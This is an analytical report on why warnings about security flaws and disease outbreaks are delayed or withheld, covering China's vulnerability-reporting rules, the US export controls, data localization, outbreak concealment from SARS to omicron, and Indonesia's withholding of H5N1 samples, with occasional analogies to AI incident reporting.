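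The ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership over accusations that it had failed to report the flaw promptly, according to Reuters' *China regulator suspends cyber security deal with Alibaba Cloud* (2021). The suspension was for six months. The Star's *Alibaba admits it was slow to report software bug after Beijing rebuke* (2021) reported that Alibaba conceded the next day that it had been slow, and said it had not realized how severe the flaw was. Someone else had already told the ministry about the flaw, in a report that ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability* dates to 9 December.

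So the ministry punished Alibaba for failing to tell the state, and there is no sign that it also punished the company for telling Apache, which the rules expressly allow. If Alibaba had copied the ministry into Chen's email, it would have met the two-day deadline without delaying the warning to Apache.

*Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022) instead says that the ministry appears to have punished Alibaba for following best practice, or something close to it. That is slightly too strong, because best practice in other countries also allows a company to tell a government. But the underlying worry is reasonable. A company that remembers the suspension may report to the ministry first and contact the maker only when it is sure the ministry is satisfied, or a researcher may decide that reporting is too much trouble. If the Log4j flaw had been reported to the ministry by 26 November,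 Chinese officials would have known about one of the most serious flaws ever found for two weeks before a fix existed.

The case is weak evidence about how China enforces the rules. The ministry may have relied on a clause in its contract with Alibaba instead of the rules. An anonymous source told Scott and colleagues that this was more likely. The ministry did not answer the Cyber Safety Review Board's question about a sanction. Losing a partnership for six months was also a small penalty for a company that China had fined $2.8 billion in an antitrust case earlier that year.

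### Did Chinese researchers report less afterwards?

Researchers cannot count warnings that nobody sent, so they looked for a chilling effect by counting the reports that did arrive. Scott and colleagues, writing for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, collected about 24,000 records from Apple, Microsoft, Red Hat, VMware and F5. These technology companies usually credit whoever reported a flaw. The team looked for a drop in credits to Chinese organizations at three points: July 2020, when a draft of the reporting duty seems to have become public; July 2021, when China published the final rules; and September 2021, when they took effect.

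Apple's and VMware's records showed no significant change at any of these points, and F5 had credited no Chinese organizations in the first place. Red Hat's records showed a large drop, but it came in April 2017, long before the rules were publicly known.

Microsoft's credits to Chinese organizations, by contrast, fell from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July and stayed near that level. To estimate what would otherwise have happened, the team built a statistical model from the earlier Chinese figures and from reports by everyone else. The model predicted about 27 Chinese credits a month after June 2020, but the actual average was just under 11, or 61% fewer.

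Most of the drop came from one company, the security firm Qihoo 360, so it is not good evidence of a chilling effect across Chinese companies. Qihoo accounted for 691 of the 1,090 Chinese credits before July 2020 and only 11 of the 230 afterwards. On 5 June 2020, the US Commerce Department put Qihoo on its Entity List, which restricts trade with the companies named on it. Scott and colleagues conclude that the listing is a more convincing explanation than the Chinese rules, which took effect more than a year later.

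Even the drop in Qihoo's credits may overstate the loss, because the number of reports credited to individuals, to organizations of unknown nationality or to no one rose by a similar amount at the same time. Microsoft may have kept using reports that Qihoo had already sent without crediting the company.

The data could easily have missed an effect of the rules themselves. The records cover less than a year under the rules, and they give the date a company published a flaw, which can be months after a researcher reported it. They do not show how long researchers waited before reporting, so if every researcher in China had started to wait an extra week for legal advice, the totals might have looked much the same.

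Cary and Del Rosso, also writing for the Atlantic Council, found a more worrying pattern in one of China's public databases. From 2018 to 2020, it published a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as pumps and power stations, but in 2022 it published ten. Cary and Del Rosso argue that if the ministry were passing its reports to manufacturers, the manufacturers would release fixes and the database would then publish the flaws. They infer that at least some manufacturers are not hearing from the ministry.

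Part of the drop has a more innocent explanation. The rules forbid publication before a fix is available, and industrial equipment can take a long time to fix, so fewer reports would have appeared in the database in 2022 even if every manufacturer had received its report on the first day. Researchers may also have lost interest in a voluntary database once the ministry had set up a compulsory one.

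Cary and Del Rosso's most direct evidence is anecdotal. At least one foreign manufacturer said that it was submitting flaws in its products to the ministry's database but not receiving other researchers' reports about those products in return, and that reports from China had decreased significantly. The decrease is consistent with a chilling effect, but one anonymous company's account can't establish how common such an effect is.

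Together, the two studies make a modest chilling effect plausible, perhaps concentrated in industrial equipment. They don't support the claim that Chinese researchers largely stopped warning foreign companies, and neither measured a delay.

Later evidence mostly concerns how states use the reports and how much companies trust each other. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules had probably helped Chinese state hackers use more previously unknown flaws, but Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to show a trend. The security company Intrinsec's report *China* (2024) describes the regulation's impact as "relativised", which suggests it was smaller than people had feared. The rules are still in force, and Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) include them in their guide to current Chinese law in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

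Some foreign security warnings have become harder for Chinese companies to get. Microsoft runs a programme that gives security companies advance notice of flaws it is about to fix, so they can protect their customers sooner. On 20 August 2025, after attackers had compromised dozens of organizations through its SharePoint software, Microsoft announced that it would limit Chinese companies' access to the programme, according to FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025). A Chinese security company that loses this notice gets the same warnings later, and so do its customers. Microsoft made this decision voluntarily, but China's reporting rules make such decisions more likely, because a foreign company has to consider that whatever it tells a Chinese partner may reach the state. A government that demands to see every AI incident report could lose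 some foreign warnings in the same way.

### The American export rule

The United States also restricts some sharing of security information. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to control certain tools for breaking into computers and the technology behind them. The US Commerce Department proposed a rule to apply these controls in 2015 and received almost 300 comments, many of which warned that the rule could cripple legitimate security research. The United States then renegotiated the controls with the other countries. Since 2017 the agreed text has excluded technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".

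The final American rule, published on 26 May 2022 (Federal Register, 2022), can require a licence to send certain cybersecurity items to a "government end user" in a listed country, such as China. The term covers ministries, state research institutes, utilities in which a government controls at least 25% of the voting shares, and individuals acting on a government's behalf. It does not cover banks, insurers or civilian hospitals.

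Microsoft objected that exporters would have to check researchers for government ties before communicating with them, and that this would discourage cross-border cooperation. The Commerce Department did not name the company in its published reply, but Nextgov's *Why Commerce Went Against Microsoft on Rule to Control Cyber Exploits* (2022) did. The department agreed that exporters would sometimes have to check, but it kept the requirement, arguing that its scope was limited and that without it foreign governments could obtain the tools through people working for them.

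How much the rule restricts an actual warning depends on a badly drafted passage. One paragraph applies the restrictions to activities related to vulnerability disclosure and incident response, but a note directly below it puts technology shared for those two purposes outside the main controls. Linklaters interprets the rule as requiring a licence before an American company sends *any* alert about a flaw in its products to a partner that the Chinese government partly owns, which is hard to defend given the note. The company should be able to send a description of the flaw and how to fix it without a licence, but might need one to send a working tool for producing or steering malicious software.

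A Californian AI developer could therefore explain an AI-assisted attack to a state-owned water company in China, but might need a licence to send it the attackers' control software for study. The developer's lawyers could easily spend a day working this out, and reading Linklaters first would make that delay more likely.

The Commerce Department expected the rule to produce only 170 extra licence applications a year, with a total paperwork cost of $2,520. One commenter called the cost a gross underestimate, though nobody proposed another figure. Microsoft was concerned that people would postpone or avoid conversations while they checked someone's affiliation, and neither number accounts for those conversations. No public example of a warning delayed by the rule seems to have emerged since 2022, so Microsoft's objection remains a sensible but untested prediction.

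### Localization and cyber defence

Localization laws can also make an attack harder to detect, because they can keep a security team from seeing every country's logs together. For example, a single odd login is usually harmless, but odd logins from the same internet address at clients in nine countries suggest a coordinated attack.

*The Risks to Cybersecurity from Data Localization* (Swire and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025) makes the most systematic case that data localization seriously harms cybersecurity. It considers only "hard" localization, meaning bans on transferring data abroad. It argues that these bans prevent international companies from managing their security as a whole, cut organizations off from the best outside security services in a global market worth roughly $300 billion a year, and reduce the information defenders can share with each other about attacks.

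They support this by examining how a ban on transferring personal data would affect each part of ISO 27002, an international standard for information security. They found that the ban would harm 13 of the standard's 14 controls. *Risks to cybersecurity from data localization, organized by techniques, tactics and procedures* (Swire, Kennedy-Mayo and colleagues, 2024) recounts this finding and extends the analysis to the particular methods that attackers and defenders use.

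This account convincingly shows how localization can interfere with defence, but it doesn't measure how often that happens. The number of controls affected also doesn't show how much time a company loses, which could be an hour under a law that affects all 14 and a month under a law that affects only one. Companies can work around part of the problem by analysing logs in each country and sending out only the results, such as an attacker's internet address. This works well for known threats but less well for the nine odd logins, because no single office would have a reason to report its own. A privacy regulator may also consider an internet address to be personal data.

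In *Does Data Localization Adequately Balance Privacy and Security?*, Demirel, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for real cases in which localization had undermined cyber defences and found "no distinct event or incident". They were students at Columbia University working for Palo Alto Networks, an American security company. They reviewed 67 policies, 18 of them still proposals, in 12 countries and the EU, and interviewed 16 policy and industry experts. They still concluded that localization harms the sharing of threat information, and that none of the national policies they reviewed explicitly made room for such sharing.

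That negative result deserves some weight, because four of the ten experts whom the students thank by name would have had good reason to mention a clear case if they had known of one. Three worked at Palo Alto Networks, which sells security services across borders and would have benefited from a vivid example of harm. The fourth worked at ITIF, which opposes localization.

However, the study included only 16 interviews, and companies rarely disclose warnings they failed to send. A missed connection between two sets of logs is even harder to find afterwards, because nobody knows there was anything to connect. The study therefore makes it unlikely that localization had caused a famous disaster by 2023, but it can't rule out many small delays.

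The students offered two case studies instead. The stronger one concerns Portugal's 2021 census, where GDPR enforcement caused a public body to lose the real-time threat monitoring it had been getting from Cloudflare, an American internet company. The study doesn't identify an attack that got through as a result, and the loss came from a privacy law that restricts transfers rather than an explicit order to store data in Portugal.

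The other case is hypothetical. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks traced the servers of GALLIUM, a Chinese hacking group, and identified targets in nine countries. The students argue that localization would have hindered this work. They may be right about strict bans, but the researchers succeeded under the laws that existed at the time.

A better test would compare how quickly one security company warns similar clients about the same attack in countries with and without hard localization. Large security companies already have most of the dates needed, but none seems to have published such a comparison as of late 2026.

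## Why have states delayed or hidden disease outbreaks?

States have hidden disease outbreaks mainly because other countries responded to honest reports with trade and travel bans. They have also reported many outbreaks late because nobody had detected them sooner, and it can be hard to tell from abroad whether a government is hiding an outbreak or doesn't know about it. Data laws played no visible part in the best-known cases, so those cases give some idea of how long other causes alone can delay a warning.

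### Four outbreaks and their costs

Peru reported its first cholera cases in January 1991. The disease spread across the whole country, with 266,763 probable cases by September, according to *Drivers of the progress achieved by Peru in reducing childhood diarrhoea mortality*. Only 0.7% of patients died, the lowest rate in Latin America. Peru's South American neighbours still banned its food immediately, and the country lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, as Laxminarayan and Malani (2006) recount in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*. That was far more than the epidemic cost Peru in health care and lost work. The loss came soon after a recession in which the economy shrank by 23% between 1987 and 1990, according to *Spatial dynamics and the basic reproduction number of the 1991–1997 Cholera epidemic*.

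Researchers disagree about how candid Peru was. The National Research Council's *Sustaining Global Surveillance and Response to Emerging Zoonotic Diseases* (2009) praises it for reporting promptly despite the cost. Worsnop's *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations* (2016) lists the same epidemic as an example of concealment. The dates better support the first account, since Peru began reporting the epidemic in the month it started.

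India suffered even greater economic losses three years later. In September 1994, doctors in Surat, an industrial city in the western state of Gujarat, diagnosed pneumonic plague, a form that spreads through the air. The news was public by about 22 September, and hundreds of thousands of people fled the city within days. More than 50 people died. Several Gulf states suspended flights, other countries banned Indian food, and estimates of India's losses run to about $2 billion, or close to $40 million for each death. The government could hide little once so many people had fled, although Worsnop counts this case as concealment too. Ignorance was at least as serious a problem, because India had not confirmed a human case of plague for almost thirty years, and experts were still arguing long afterwards about whether the disease in Surat had been plague.

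The International Health Regulations (IHR) of the time covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so Peru and India had a clear duty to report, but China had no such duty when severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new and often fatal lung disease, appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002. The provincial health authorities told the ministry in Beijing about a cluster of unusual pneumonia that same month. The ministry reported 300 cases and five deaths to the WHO on 11 February 2003. It later dated the start of the outbreak to 16 November, according to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*, which makes the delay 87 days. ProMED-mail, an independent electronic service for outbreak news, had carried the story on 10 February, the day before the ministry's report.

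Foreign doctors could do little with that first notice. Later in February, a doctor from Guangdong spent one night at a hotel in Hong Kong and infected at least 16 other people, including a tourist from Toronto, a flight attendant from Singapore and a businessman who travelled on to Vietnam. China did not let WHO teams into Guangdong until early April, so the alert took almost three months and the technical detail nearly two more. SARS reached 29 countries and cost the world economy an estimated $30–100 billion. The final count was 8,422 cases and 916 deaths, according to *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks in global health surveillance systems associated with country transparency?*, which attributes the initial delay to the Chinese government's fear of political and economic consequences. Laxminarayan and Malani think an earlier report could have saved many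 hundreds of lives.

South Africa, by contrast, reported a new variant of the COVID-19 virus quickly in November 2021, and other countries still punished it. Its laboratories found the heavily mutated variant, later named omicron, in samples taken from 9 November onwards. South Africa told the WHO on 24 November and the public on 25 November. The revised IHR required states to report a grave event within 24 hours of detecting it, and South Africa came close to that. Britain suspended flights from South Africa and five nearby countries on 26 November, and dozens of other governments imposed restrictions within a week. South African tour operators estimated that customers cancelled bookings worth about 1 billion rand (roughly $60 million) in the first two days.

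The Dutch authorities soon found omicron in samples from 19 and 23 November, so the variant had reached Europe before South Africa announced it. Few governments singled out the Netherlands for a travel ban. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the travel bans against South Africa amounted to punishing it for being good at genetic sequencing. Think Global Health, a health policy website, concludes that other countries may be less likely to report if they expect the same treatment.

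### When hiding looks cheaper than reporting

A government that has found an outbreak has to choose between two losses. Five quantities are enough for a simple model of the choice:

- **C**, the reporting penalty
- **B**, the value of the aid the state receives if it reports
- **S**, the loss it avoids because early control works better
- **p**, the chance that somebody exposes the outbreak if the state hides it
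- **D**, the extra cost of being caught, such as lost trust

A state that reports pays C but gains B and S, so its result is B + S − C. A state that hides the outbreak gets neither benefit. With probability p it pays the penalty anyway, plus the extra cost, so its expected result is −p(C + D). Reporting is better if B + S − C is greater than −p(C + D), which is the same as:

B + S + p(C + D) > C

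Suppose C is 100, B is 20, S is 10 and D is 30. A state that reports the outbreak then loses 70, while a state that hides it loses 130 if someone exposes it and nothing otherwise. The expected losses are equal when p, the chance of exposure, is 70/130, or about 0.54. A government that puts p at 40% expects to lose 52 by hiding the outbreak, so it doesn't report. If it puts p at 70%, it expects to lose 91, so it reports.

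| Change to the example | Chance of exposure above which reporting pays |
|---|---|
| None | 70/130 = 0.54 |
| Aid rises by 20 | 50/130 = 0.38 |
| Penalty falls by 20 | 50/110 = 0.45 |
| Extra cost of being caught rises by 20 | 70/150 = 0.47 |
| Penalty doubles to 200 | 170/230 = 0.74 |

Adding 20 units of aid encourages reporting more than taking 20 units off the penalty, because a state caught hiding an outbreak also faces the penalty. Lowering it therefore reduces the expected losses from both reporting and hiding, whereas only a state that reports receives the aid. In practice, though, penalties are often so much larger than aid that there is more room to reduce them. The National Research Council says that medical assistance is often worth several orders of magnitude less than sanctions cost.

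The model fits the four cases reasonably well, although nobody can know what the officials were thinking. Cholera in Peru and panic in Surat were impossible to hide for long, so p was close to 1. An official in Guangdong in November 2002 could have hoped that a few cases of pneumonia would die out unnoticed. The Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing International Infectious Disease Outbreaks to Protect Public Health* explains that the old IHR left national governments in control of what the WHO heard, which made that hope more reasonable. South Africa had good reason to expect exposure, because laboratories in Botswana and Hong Kong had sequenced the same variant. It may also have reported simply because its scientists thought they should, a motive the model leaves out unless D includes guilt about hiding an outbreak.

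Another weakness is that the model has only two options, while a real government can also wait a week and decide again. Waiting is tempting if the outbreak might end by itself and the penalty won't grow in the meantime. In *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks*, published in Resources, Laxminarayan and Malani suggest that sanctions proportional to an outbreak's size when it is reported would help, because the penalty would then grow if the outbreak grew while the government waited.

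Their formal model from 2006 treats exposure differently. A small outbreak stays secret unless it grows into an epidemic, which no government can hide. Outside aid lowers the chance of an epidemic from some value q₀ to a lower value q₁. If E is what an epidemic would cost the government, it reports when:

C ≤ (q₀ − q₁) × E

E includes the sanctions that would follow an epidemic and the deaths it would cause, weighted by how much the government cares about them. The government discounts both because they lie in the future. Suppose reporting would bring losses of 100 and aid would cut the chance of an epidemic from 50% to 30%. Reporting is then worthwhile only if E is at least 500. If the government counts the deaths as a loss of 600 and the sanctions as a loss of 100, E is 700 (ignoring the discount), and it reports. A government that faced the same disease and sanctions but gave the deaths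 half as much weight would have an E of 400 and would not report.

Laxminarayan and Malani use this model to question several standard remedies. Punishing states for failing to report has little effect, because the WHO can prove the failure only after an epidemic has started, when the state is already suffering enormous losses. False alarms also discourage reporting, since a mistaken report brings sanctions and unneeded medical aid. When choosing tests, health authorities usually worry most about missing an outbreak, but a test that rarely gives false positives could lead to more reports.

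Sanctions imposed by other countries on mere suspicion can encourage reporting. Suppose the state in the first example has already lost 60 of the 100 to sanctions prompted by rumours. Reporting now adds only 40 to its losses and still brings 30 in aid and early control, for a net loss of 10. Hiding risks the remaining 40 plus the 30 for being caught. The threshold for p therefore falls from 0.54 to 10/70, or about 0.14. This effect on incentives doesn't make such sanctions fair, since a country with no outbreak would suffer the same losses from the same rumours.

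### Why the penalties continue

All governments would gain if everyone reported outbreaks early and no one overreacted. But each government has reasons to close its border when an outbreak begins abroad, so its promise of restraint is not credible. Worsnop, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, calls this a commitment problem and traces it back at least to medieval Europe, where local authorities understated plague to avoid quarantines and closed trade routes. In 2005, states tried to solve the problem by revising the International Health Regulations (IHR) to let the WHO advise them, during an outbreak, whether barriers were justified.

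During the 2009 H1N1 influenza (swine flu) pandemic, the WHO advised against trade and travel restrictions, but 47 of its 193 member states imposed them. Mexico, where the virus originated, lost $2.3 billion in trade that spring. More than 40 countries banned pork from affected countries, although the WHO and the World Trade Organization had said that pork did not spread the virus.

Worsnop used data on all 193 states to find which had imposed barriers and how quickly. Democracies with weak health systems were more likely than other states to impose them, and did so sooner. Worsnop argues that these governments wanted political cover. An elected government that expects to handle an outbreak badly can at least show voters that it tried to keep the disease out. In Good Authority's *China's coronavirus outbreak has prompted some travel restrictions. That could backfire* (2020), Worsnop gives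 the example of Jordan, which banned American pork even though it imported almost none. A Jordanian official said the ban was meant to calm the public.

The result is fairly persuasive because most of the barriers targeted the United States, which governments usually hesitate to offend. It also held after controls for trade ties, exposure to the disease and what neighbouring states had done. The United States issued diplomatic warnings but did not retaliate, so the governments that ignored the WHO seem to have judged the risk correctly.

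During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, close to 25% of states again imposed barriers that the WHO had advised against, the same share as in 2009, according to *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017). Worsnop argues that the WHO may make matters worse when it declares an international emergency. The declaration is supposed to coordinate the response, but frightened voters also take it as a sign that the outbreak is serious, and it adds no penalty for governments that impose barriers.

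Later evidence is consistent with this. Foreign Policy (2020) reported that more than 70 countries restricted travel from China when the WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency in January 2020. *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision* (Worsnop and colleagues, 2022) found that more states imposed border restrictions around the WHO's emergency declaration and again around its pandemic announcement. The timing alone can't prove that the announcements caused the restrictions, because the news was already getting worse when the WHO made the announcements.

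Countries don't always respond to a reported outbreak with a ban. After the United States confirmed bird flu in dairy cattle in March 2024, Canada required tests for lactating cattle from the US, while Colombia restricted beef from the affected states, according to *International border restrictions during COVID-19 as global health security theatre*. Canada's measure matched the actual risk much more closely because it let healthy animals through.

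Researchers disagree about how often barriers are useless. Worsnop argues that they do little to stop diseases, because infected people may have no symptoms and travellers find other routes. But Laxminarayan and Malani argue that travel restrictions can limit the spread of a disease. If such restrictions work even some of the time, the commitment problem is harder to solve, because a government would have to give up a measure that might protect its own people in exchange for better warnings later.

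### Unwilling or unable?

Governments report many outbreaks late because they detect them late, not because they fear penalties. The West African Ebola epidemic probably began in Guinea in December 2013, but nobody identified the virus until March 2014. Think Global Health attributes that delay to weak disease surveillance.

Slow detection appears to account for much of the difference in delays between rich and poor regions. Adhiambo, writing for the science news site SciDev.Net, reports on a study of nearly 400 outbreaks that the WHO verified between 1996 and 2009. In Africa, outbreaks were discovered an average of 30 days after their estimated start and first publicly communicated after 43 days. In the Western Pacific, a region that includes China, the averages were 4 and 18 days. The gap between discovery and communication was therefore similar, at 13 days in Africa and 14 in the Western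 Pacific. Almost all of Africa's extra delay came before anyone had found the outbreak, so fear of a reporting penalty does not explain it well. These gaps are rough estimates because they come from subtracting one average from another, and the first public communication may not have come from the government.

Talwar, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, surveyed 56 field epidemiologists, who investigate outbreaks on the spot, in 19 countries and territories. They also ranked lack of capacity first among the barriers to reporting, but not by much. Half said that a shortage of staff had a high impact on reporting, compared with 43% for fear of punishment or blame, 39% for pressure not to report, and 36% for fear of economic damage. Privacy, the concern closest to a data localization law, came last at 14%, although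 another 52% said that it had some impact. One respondent said that a data privacy law had kept health officials from getting the information they needed to trace contacts.

The sample was small and people chose whether to take part, so a gap of a few percentage points means little. Most respondents worked in lower-middle-income countries, where staff shortages are common. They also described reports inside their own countries more often than notices to the WHO.

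In 2019, Worsnop used data on how promptly states reported outbreaks from 1996 to 2014 to test whether poor surveillance alone explained late reports or whether states' incentives to conceal outbreaks also contributed. Worsnop found evidence that unwillingness, as well as inability, leads to delays. Worsnop still considers better surveillance critical but doubts that it will be enough unless states also suffer less harm from reporting.

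This is evidence against the view that states only need more laboratories, but it doesn't show that unwillingness is the larger cause. Researchers can't observe willingness directly, so they have to infer it from a state's circumstances. A dataset of reported outbreaks also leaves out those that governments successfully hid, which probably makes unwillingness look less important than it is.

Changes in the incentives to report provide a clearer test, because a country's laboratories do not suddenly get worse when reporting becomes less attractive. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examines two such changes using meningitis reports from 54 African countries. In 1988, after an outbreak during the Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia began requiring pilgrims to be vaccinated. The vaccine cost $55, too much for many travellers, and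 Saudi officials reportedly concentrated on those from countries with the disease. A government that reported meningitis could therefore make the pilgrimage harder for its own citizens. The incentive changed again in 1996, when an international group set up by the WHO began supplying cheap vaccine to countries that could document an epidemic.

Before 1988, the share of countries that reported any meningitis was roughly stable. It fell by about five percentage points a year under the Saudi rules, then rose by about six a year once reports could bring vaccine. Neither change should have affected measles reports, and their trend did not change significantly at either point. When the team used measles as a control, the estimated decline in meningitis reporting shrank to about three points a year and became statistically weak, while the rise remained strong.

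Most of the fall occurred outside the "meningitis belt", the 21 countries where the disease is most common. The simple model explains this well. Nobody would have believed a belt country that claimed to have no meningitis, but a country with only a few cases in normal years could stop reporting without much risk of being caught.

The study has limits, which its authors acknowledge. Vaccination might have prevented some outbreaks after 1988, though reports should then have fallen in the worst-affected countries too. The WHO introduced a standard method for reporting meningitis along with the vaccine supply, and the new method probably explains part of the later rise in reports. Even so, the evidence that the vaccine supply encouraged reporting is stronger than the evidence that the Saudi rules discouraged it.

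Bird flu in Asia shows how the two causes can combine. Vietnam declared an outbreak of the H5N1 strain on 8 January 2004, Laos on 14 January, Thailand and Cambodia on 23 January, and Indonesia on 25 January, although the strain had been unofficially detected in Indonesian poultry by August 2003. The National Research Council considers it very unlikely that the disease reached all these countries within the same few weeks. It attributes the delays partly to poor laboratories and a lack of skilled staff, and partly to pressure from people who feared for poultry exports and tourism. The closeness of the dates is easier to explain by incentives than by weak laboratories or staffing, because once Vietnam had reported, buyers would suspect its neighbours anyway, so the neighbours had less to lose by admitting to an outbreak.

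Lack of capacity best explains delays in the weeks before anyone has identified a disease, while unwillingness to report best explains delays after officials know about it, as with SARS. But unwillingness may also reduce capacity. In Laxminarayan and Malani's model, a government first decides how much to spend on looking for outbreaks, and it has less reason to look if it would not want to report one. Foreign money for surveillance may then mostly replace what the government would have spent itself, and if donors pay only for reports, the government may look even less. A country might therefore lack a laboratory because it is poor, because its government decided it was better off not knowing about outbreaks, or both.

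### Outbreaks that local officials hid

A national government can only report what its local officials tell it, and they may have stronger reasons to keep quiet. Suppose a cholera warning would cost a resort town 100 in lost bookings and save the whole country 150, of which the town would get 10. The national government would gain from the warning, but the mayor would lose. An epidemiologist told Talwar and colleagues about a very similar case, in which a tourist municipality refused to declare a cholera outbreak because it feared for the local economy.

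Officials can face personal penalties over an outbreak. Another epidemiologist described a province that would not pass on a report of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that was unusual there, because the outbreak could have caused trouble for the head of the provincial hospital. A third respondent said that health staff in poorer countries often conceal outbreaks because they regard them as evidence of their own mistakes. Fear of trade bans plays no part in such cases, so a promise by other countries not to impose them would not help.

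Officials sometimes report an outbreak under a less alarming name. According to the National Research Council, officials in India recorded cholera as gastroenteritis, officials in Thailand first called bird flu avian cholera, and several Caribbean countries reported dengue fever as a "viral fever" to protect tourism. A mislabeled outbreak is harder to detect than an unreported one, because higher authorities do receive a report.

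Farmers face similar choices about reporting disease. According to the National Research Council, small and medium-sized contract poultry farmers in central Java worried that officials would kill their birds before a laboratory had confirmed the disease. They also distrusted the compensation schemes or thought the payments were too low. People who kept only a few chickens were afraid to report directly to the government. Reporting could also anger their neighbours, because officials would kill other people's birds within two to five kilometres. Some ate or sold the dead birds instead of reporting them.

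Local and national officials share responsibility for the SARS delay. Think Global Health says that local officials played down both SARS and, years later, the first cases of COVID-19, probably to avoid economic damage and the disruption of important political meetings. It says this kept Beijing from recognizing how serious the outbreaks were. But Guangdong had told the health ministry about the unusual pneumonia in November 2002. Local officials may have made it sound milder than it was, which could explain some of the ministry's slowness, but not why the national authorities kept WHO teams out of Guangdong until April, seven weeks after reporting 300 cases.

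Strict reporting chains make it easier for local officials to block a report, because each office can stop it from reaching the next. In the province that blocked the chikungunya report, doctors sometimes got around this by contacting someone they knew at the national health ministry. The provincial office would insist that the doctor was mistaken and that the patients had dengue or some other common disease, but the ministry investigated anyway.

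## What happens when a state claims the samples or data as its own?

Other countries may then know about an outbreak but lack the material they need to fight it. In 2007 Indonesia reported its human cases of H5N1 bird flu but withheld its virus samples for most of the year, because it wanted affordable vaccines in return. The WHO's member states eventually agreed to a limited version of that exchange. In January 2020 the Chinese authorities held back the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 without asking for anything in return, so there was no demand for other countries to negotiate over.

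When a state reports an outbreak but withholds samples, other countries can still warn their hospitals and check travellers. But without a sample of the virus or its genome (its full genetic sequence), their laboratories can't easily confirm cases, see whether the virus is adapting to people, or start work on a vaccine. The nearest equivalent in an AI incident would be sending the alert but withholding the technical detail and the underlying records.

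### Indonesia's argument

For about fifty years, countries had sent influenza samples to a network of WHO laboratories without asking for anything in return. The laboratories used the samples to track the virus, and manufacturers used them to make vaccines. Rich countries bought most of the vaccine, so a WHO official quoted in Intellectual Property Watch's *Indonesian avian flu stance reveals potential weakness in global system* (2007) called the system a "north-north process".

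H5N1 upset this arrangement because the samples that mattered most now came from poorer countries. Indonesia reported 116 human cases between July 2005 and December 2007, more than any other country, and 81% were fatal (Hong 2018, *Viral Sovereignty*).

Indonesia stopped sending samples in late 2006, reportedly in response to news that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had given the WHO (Fidler 2008, *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*). The WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without the supplying countries' consent.

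The complaint was strong. Poor countries gave away samples that companies in rich countries turned into patented products, which the poor countries then couldn't afford. In a pandemic, they might not have been able to get these products even with money. Elbe's *Haggling over viruses* describes governments scrambling to stockpile drugs and vaccines that the world could not produce enough of. A country with no vaccine factory and no advance contract could expect to wait longest, even if the virus had come from its own patients.

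Indonesia also had a respectable legal case. The WHO network rested on custom rather than a treaty, and the version of the IHR in force in 2006 did not cover influenza. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity recognizes each state's authority over the genetic resources in its territory and requires outsiders to obtain its consent on agreed terms. Indonesia treated its viruses as such a resource. Most developing countries supported it, according to *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (2008), which sets out the Indonesian position.

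The 2009 swine flu pandemic suggested that Indonesia had been right to worry about vaccines. WHO laboratories passed the new virus on to those preparing vaccine strains within days, as *Pandemic Influenza Vaccines* notes, but countries still had very unequal access to the resulting vaccines.

### The objections

Withholding the samples endangered people who had no influence over vaccine prices, including Indonesians. Specialists needed the viruses to judge whether H5N1 was becoming more dangerous and to keep diagnostic tests accurate. A pandemic strain that emerged in Indonesia would probably have killed Indonesians first. Indonesia could in principle have shared the samples for surveillance and refused only their commercial use, but companies could get samples for free once they were in the network, so Indonesia had little leverage after sending them.

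Fidler also doubts that the biodiversity treaty fits viruses. Governments wrote it partly to stop foreign companies from profiting unfairly from plants and animals that local people had looked after. Indonesians had not looked after H5N1 in this way, and everyone wanted to get rid of it. The treaty's members had also discussed bird flu as a threat to biodiversity rather than as part of it.

The United States argued that the revised IHR, which took effect in June 2007, obliged states to share viruses without preconditions. That duty is hard to find in the text, which requires states to provide "public health information", such as laboratory results and numbers of deaths, but never mentions a duty to send samples. An earlier draft listed "materials and samples" separately for suspected deliberate attacks, but the negotiators dropped that provision. Fidler sets out both readings but doesn't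 choose between them. Indonesia's seems closer to the wording, while the American one is closer to the purpose of the rules.

The most lasting objection is to the precedent Indonesia set. As Fidler points out, Indonesia showed other states that withholding samples could force the WHO and rich countries to negotiate. A government facing a new disease might therefore seek a deal before it cooperates.

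### The 2011 influenza framework

The negotiations took more than four years. In March 2007 the United States and Japan agreed to provide $18 million to help six developing countries, including Indonesia, build up vaccine production and a stockpile, but the dispute continued. In May the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, called for prompt sharing of viruses and fairer access to vaccines. Indonesia reportedly sent samples from two fatal cases in Bali that September but did not give up its claim.

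In 2011 the World Health Assembly unanimously adopted WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*. Under it, countries share influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic with the WHO's laboratory network. Manufacturers that use the network pay an annual contribution, which funds pandemic preparation and response. Companies and others outside the network that receive the viruses also sign contracts that let the WHO call on a share of their vaccines, drugs or test kits in a pandemic. WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework* describes these contracts as legally binding advance supply agreements.

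WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports $350 million collected, more than 100 supply contracts signed and 86 countries supported. The contracts secure about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production for WHO, or about 440 million doses if manufacturers made 4 billion in the first year of an influenza pandemic.

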